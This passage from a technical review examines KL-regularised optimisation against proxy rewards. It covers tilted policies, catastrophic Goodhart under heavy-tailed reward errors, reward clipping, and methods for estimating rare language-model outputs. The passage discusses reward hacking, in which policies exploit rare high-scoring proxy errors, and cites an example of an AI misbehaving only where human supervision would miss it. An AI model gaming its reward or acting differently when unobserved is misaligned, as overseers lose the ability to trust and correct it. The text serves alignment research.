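The constant can help to locate the peak if gold scores are available for some base-model responses. Let g be the gold reward. As λ increases, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance, and the average gold reward changes at a rate equal to Cov_πλ(g, r), the covariance of the two rewards under the tilted policy. The average gold reward rises while responses with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and falls once that relation reverses among the responses that are likely under the tilted policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula in which the total gain in average gold reward from the base model to πλ is the covariance, under the base model, of g and exp(λr)/Z(λ). A developer could therefore score one set of base-model responses with the gold reward and several proxies, and compare the proxies before training on any of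 them.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the same idea to choose how strongly to select at inference time. It shows that the tilted policy's gold reward rises and then collapses as drift increases. Best-of-Poisson, the paper's randomised version of best-of-n, has a surplus of at most 0.007 nats when proxy scores are uniformly distributed, so it is a low-compute substitute for the tilted policy.

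The paper tested the method on trained proxies with 44 million parameters, using an established reward model, AlpacaRM, as the gold reward. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell, the method found the best n. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best choice was to use the base model unchanged.

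The paper also claims to prove that the average gold reward can have at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded gold reward, and in that form it is false. One counterexample has four kinds of response with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the proportions 1 : 10^−2 : 10^−6 : 10^−12. The average gold reward is 0.01 for the base model, 0.83 at λ = 6.9, 0.17 at λ = 11.5 and 0.99 at λ = 18.4. The claim does hold if the average gold reward for a given proxy score rises up to some score and falls after it. Otherwise, the gold reward may rise again after its first peak, so a search that stops there may miss a better one.

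Nobody appears to have published a plot of trained policies' gold reward against their required or surplus drift. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and Aouad and colleagues report gold rewards only for ideal policies and best-of-n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied trained policies but did not test for reward hacking. Someone repeating the experiment by Gao and colleagues could fill this gap with little extra work, by scoring a few thousand base-model responses per prompt with the proxy and splitting each checkpoint's drift into required and surplus parts. That many responses is enough for required drifts of up to about 8 nats. Varying the KL penalty and the training method would show whether the gold reward follows the required drift, the total drift or neither.

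## Rare responses with very high reward

The calculations so far assume that Z(λ) is finite. Whether it is finite depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the base model, and a sample of ordinary size contains little information about that rate.

### When the constant is infinite

Suppose the base model's rewards for a prompt follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, so that a response scores above x with probability exp(−x). Then

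Z(λ) = ∫₀^∞ exp(λr)·exp(−r) dr = 1/(1 − λ)

for λ below 1, and Z is infinite from λ = 1 on. At λ = 0.9 the constant is 10, and the tilted policy has an average reward of 10 and a drift of 6.70 nats. At λ = 1 there is no tilted policy, because no number can make the reweighted probabilities sum to one. KL-penalised training then has no ideal solution, since for every policy there is another with a higher value of the penalised objective.

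A finite sample still gives a finite estimate. The table compares the true log-constant with the median of log Ẑ, the plain estimate from base-model samples. The third column is for a version that caps rewards at 40.

| λ | Log-constant | Log-constant with cap at 40 | Estimate, 1,000 samples | Estimate, 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | infinite | 3.71 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
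| 2 | infinite | 40.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 |

At λ = 1, a thousand times as many samples raise the estimate by only about 0.6 nats, which could be mistaken for the usual downward bias of log Ẑ. The sample standard error is also finite, although the true variance, which depends on Z(2λ), is infinite for λ ≥ 0.5. The test that Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed would help, because at λ = 1 the largest of a thousand weights typically makes up more than a tenth of the total, far above the test's threshold of 0.01.

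A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx)·P(r > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws and log-normal distributions are examples. Since Z(λ) is at least exp(λx)·P(r > x) for every x, Z is infinite for heavy-tailed rewards at every positive λ.

A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses, so one of them has the highest reward, r_max. Z is then at most exp(λ·r_max), so it cannot be infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) acknowledge this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

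The normalising constant Z can be finite and still be impossible to estimate by sampling. With rewards capped at 40 and λ = 2, half of Z comes from responses at the cap, which the base model produces about four times in 10^18 attempts. A million samples will miss these responses and give the same estimate of log Z as without the cap, 15.1, when the true value is 40.7.

### High reward at almost no drift

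Kwa and colleagues' main theorem is that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a drift below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. It scales down the probabilities of the other responses to compensate. The boosted responses each score more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The drift is at most about (c/t)·log[1/P(r > t)]. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the drift shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain in reward stays at roughly c or more.

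For example, suppose a response scores above x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average reward is 1.5, and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by 15 with a drift of 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a drift of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same construction requires a drift of about c nats for a gain of c, however high the threshold.

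The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error. If the gold reward is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no drift has almost the same average gold reward as the base model. If the error is heavy-tailed, some of these policies still have an enormous average proxy reward, with almost no improvement in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

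Drift would be a very poor measure of optimisation pressure for such a policy, because 0.0003 nats suggests that training has hardly changed the model. Splitting the drift would not help either, because policies can reach any average reward with drift arbitrarily close to zero, so the required drift is zero at every reward.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that it samples, and it is unlikely to sample one that occurs once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues also expect that reward and drift will more likely both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, so real gains are still possible. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can then increase it most easily by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality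 of its other responses fall.

They prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the gold reward. If the gold reward has no upper limit, its average under the tilted policy grows without limit as β tends to zero. This happens because the exponential of λ times the sum of the gold reward and the error splits into one factor for each, so the gold reward is tilted as if it were the only reward. As stated, the theorem also covers exponential tails, but for those the tilted policy does not exist at small β. The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that Z is finite at every λ.

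The error must also be independent of the gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Only mediocre responses can have a large error, so as we select for higher and higher proxy scores, the average gold reward approaches a limit of 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but between −1 and 1, a higher gold reward makes a given high proxy score much more likely.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and gold reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

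### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier.

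They also searched for high-scoring texts with an optimiser designed to find adversarial prompts. The best text had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so this text would not lead to catastrophic Goodhart.

These results make an extreme tail less likely but can't exclude one. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses with probabilities far below 1 in 16,000, such as the hidden kind of response in the earlier annealing example. The optimiser also searched only a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests measured the tail of the reward, whereas the theorem about gold reward depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed reward could combine a heavy-tailed gold reward with a heavy-tailed error, though they consider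 this unusual.

### How much reward a nat can buy

For light tails, drift does limit the reward. Suppose that the centred log-constant is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Such rewards are called sub-Gaussian. The any-policy identity implies λE_q[r] − KL(q‖π0) ≤ ψ(λ), so for every policy q and every λ > 0

E_q[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ λσ²/2 + KL(q‖π0)/λ.

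The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

E_q[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ √(2σ²·KL(q‖π0)).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives this bound and stresses that no training algorithm can beat it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the tilted policy's gain is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain reaches the bound.

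For tails that fall roughly exponentially, the bound has an extra term c·KL, where c is larger when the tail falls more slowly. The exponential rewards from above have σ = 1 and c = 1. At a drift of 6.70 nats, the tilted policy gains 9, and the bound is 3.66 + 6.70 = 10.4. With normal rewards of the same standard deviation, the gain would be at most 3.66.

The same paper suggests raising the limit by using a base model with heavier reward tails. This helps if the highest scores belong to excellent responses, but does harm if they are reward model errors. We also cannot establish σ from a sample, because the condition has to hold for every λ, including values where responses missing from the sample dominate Z.

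### What clipping repairs

Clipping replaces every reward above a cap with the cap, and often every reward below a floor with the floor. If the clipped rewards span a range of width w, Z is finite and no policy can raise the average reward by more than w·√(KL/2) over the base model. In the power-law example, the policy with a drift of 0.15 nats raises the average reward by 15 without clipping, but by only 0.085 with a cap of 10.

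Capping the reward makes Z easy to estimate only if the cap is low. The relative variance of the plain estimator is at most [exp(λw) − 1]/N, so a few thousand samples are enough when λw is about 5. When λw is 80, as in the exponential example with λ = 2 and a cap of w = 40, the bound is too large to be useful and the estimate is far too low.

Clipping a response's reward also doesn't make the response any better. In the power-law example, about one base-model response in 1,000 reaches the cap of 10, so a strongly tilted policy produces almost only these responses and drifts by about 6.9 nats. If their high scores are errors, the gold reward may not improve at all.

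Sometimes the cap introduces an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the size of very large gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1.

The cap also has to apply to each response's reward rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and subtracts the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can nearly maximise the bounded term with almost no drift, so every near-optimal policy has about the same gold reward as the base model.

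### Probabilities too small to sample

With a right-or-wrong reward, the earlier formula for Z gives the base model's success rate as p = [Z(λ) − 1]/[exp(λ) − 1]. Knowing Z is therefore equivalent to knowing p, and under a strong tilt an error in log p produces an equal error in log Z. Estimating such probabilities is a research problem of its own, and the "success" is usually a failure that developers want to prevent. UK AISI gives the example of an AI system that misbehaves only in the very rare cases where human supervision would fail to catch it.

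Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for this task. They vary the input, whereas estimating Z for a prompt involves varying the response. Inputs come from one of eight distributions with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code, and the model always outputs its most likely next token. Each method must estimate the probability that this output is a given target token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. The targets had probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each method could use roughly 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

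Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. The first, ITGIS, changes the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate how much the token contributes to the target's score. The second, MHIS, uses Metropolis–Hastings moves to sample whole inputs from a tilted distribution whose reward is the target's score. It therefore needs a normalising constant, which they get from the average of exp(−λr) over the tilted samples. This is the reciprocal formula that can fail badly under a strong tilt, but they report that most of the error came from other steps.

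The other two methods need no example of the rare output. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations just before the output layer for n ordinary inputs. It splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations. QLD then counts how many of these would produce the target. The count is accurate only if the two parts are independent. The second method, a simpler baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

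Wu and Hilton report average squared errors in log-probability. The square roots below give a typical error in nats.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Normal fit | 2.40 | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| QLD | 1.96 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| ITGIS | 1.49 | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| MHIS | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.68 |

Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of four to six. These figures understate the error of the raw estimates, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to true probabilities, partly to deal with estimates of zero.

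They still see promise in methods like QLD, and explain why with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Every sampling method in the earlier sections has to find the rare response first. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops a method that beats Monte Carlo without sampling, but for simple networks with random weights rather than trained language models.

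Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark without the fitted adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high. Their method works on activations and raises a threshold on the target's score in stages. At each stage it drops the activations below the threshold, copies the others and moves the copies at random. The probability estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. This method had a lower error than QLD in log-probability, the scale that matters for log Z, but QLD did better when the loss penalised underestimates heavily.

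### Varying the response

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses similar stages to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses. It too varies the prompt, with a deterministic response to each. Three other studies from 2026 fix the prompt and vary the response, as the definition of Z requires.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful response by importance sampling. They make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample from this altered model and reweight the responses. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But the comparison used 10,000 plain samples per query and left out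 queries for which these contained no harmful response, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below 10^−4. One of their estimates, 5 × 10^−12, could be much too low if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful response that the original would give.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, come closest to the annealed estimation of Z for text. They sampled 100-token stories from tilted versions of TinyStories-8M, using moves that regenerate the end of a story and ten tilt strengths in each direction. One of their rewards was a readability index that rises as text becomes harder to read. To estimate the constants, they pooled the stories from all tilt strengths and solved the equations

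Z(λj) = Σ_i exp(λj·r_i) / Σ_k [N_k·exp(λk·r_i)/Z(λk)],

where i runs over the pooled stories and N_k is the number sampled at λk. Stories from the base model, for which Z(0) = 1, fix the scale. This method, called MBAR, comes from chemistry and lets every story contribute to every constant.

Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach with the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million. Doubling the number of moves changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their own size, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude. They also had to cap the readability index at 15, because without the cap, a chain that found a rare story with a very high score rejected almost every later proposal. Some of the extreme stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave them a surprisingly high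 probability.

Another approach is to extrapolate the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits the highest values in a small evaluation and predicts how often worse cases will occur in deployment. A log-normal fit severely underestimated these frequencies. Extrapolating rewards this way would make the estimate of Z depend on the assumed shape of the tail, which also determines whether Z is finite.

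The best data for checking estimators come from *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). For each of 20 prompts, they sampled 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B and labelled them for behaviours such as profanity or switching to Chinese. For 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour, these samples give the behaviour's probability to within about 5%, and hence the log normalising constant for the matching binary reward to within about 0.05 nats.

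Xun and colleagues used 21 of these combinations to test how closely samplers could match the strong-tilt limit, which is the base model restricted to responses that show the behaviour. Methods that only changed the prompt or the activations stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls and stayed far from this target. Fine-tuning on examples found by plain sampling overtook them after about a million calls. GFlowNet training and contrastive twists did no better overall than this fine-tuning, although both had only yes-or-no labels to learn from. For a behaviour with probability 10^−5, a million plain samples would give log Z to within roughly 0.3 nats, so training a sampler for a single estimate is no more worthwhile here than it was for the toxic stories.
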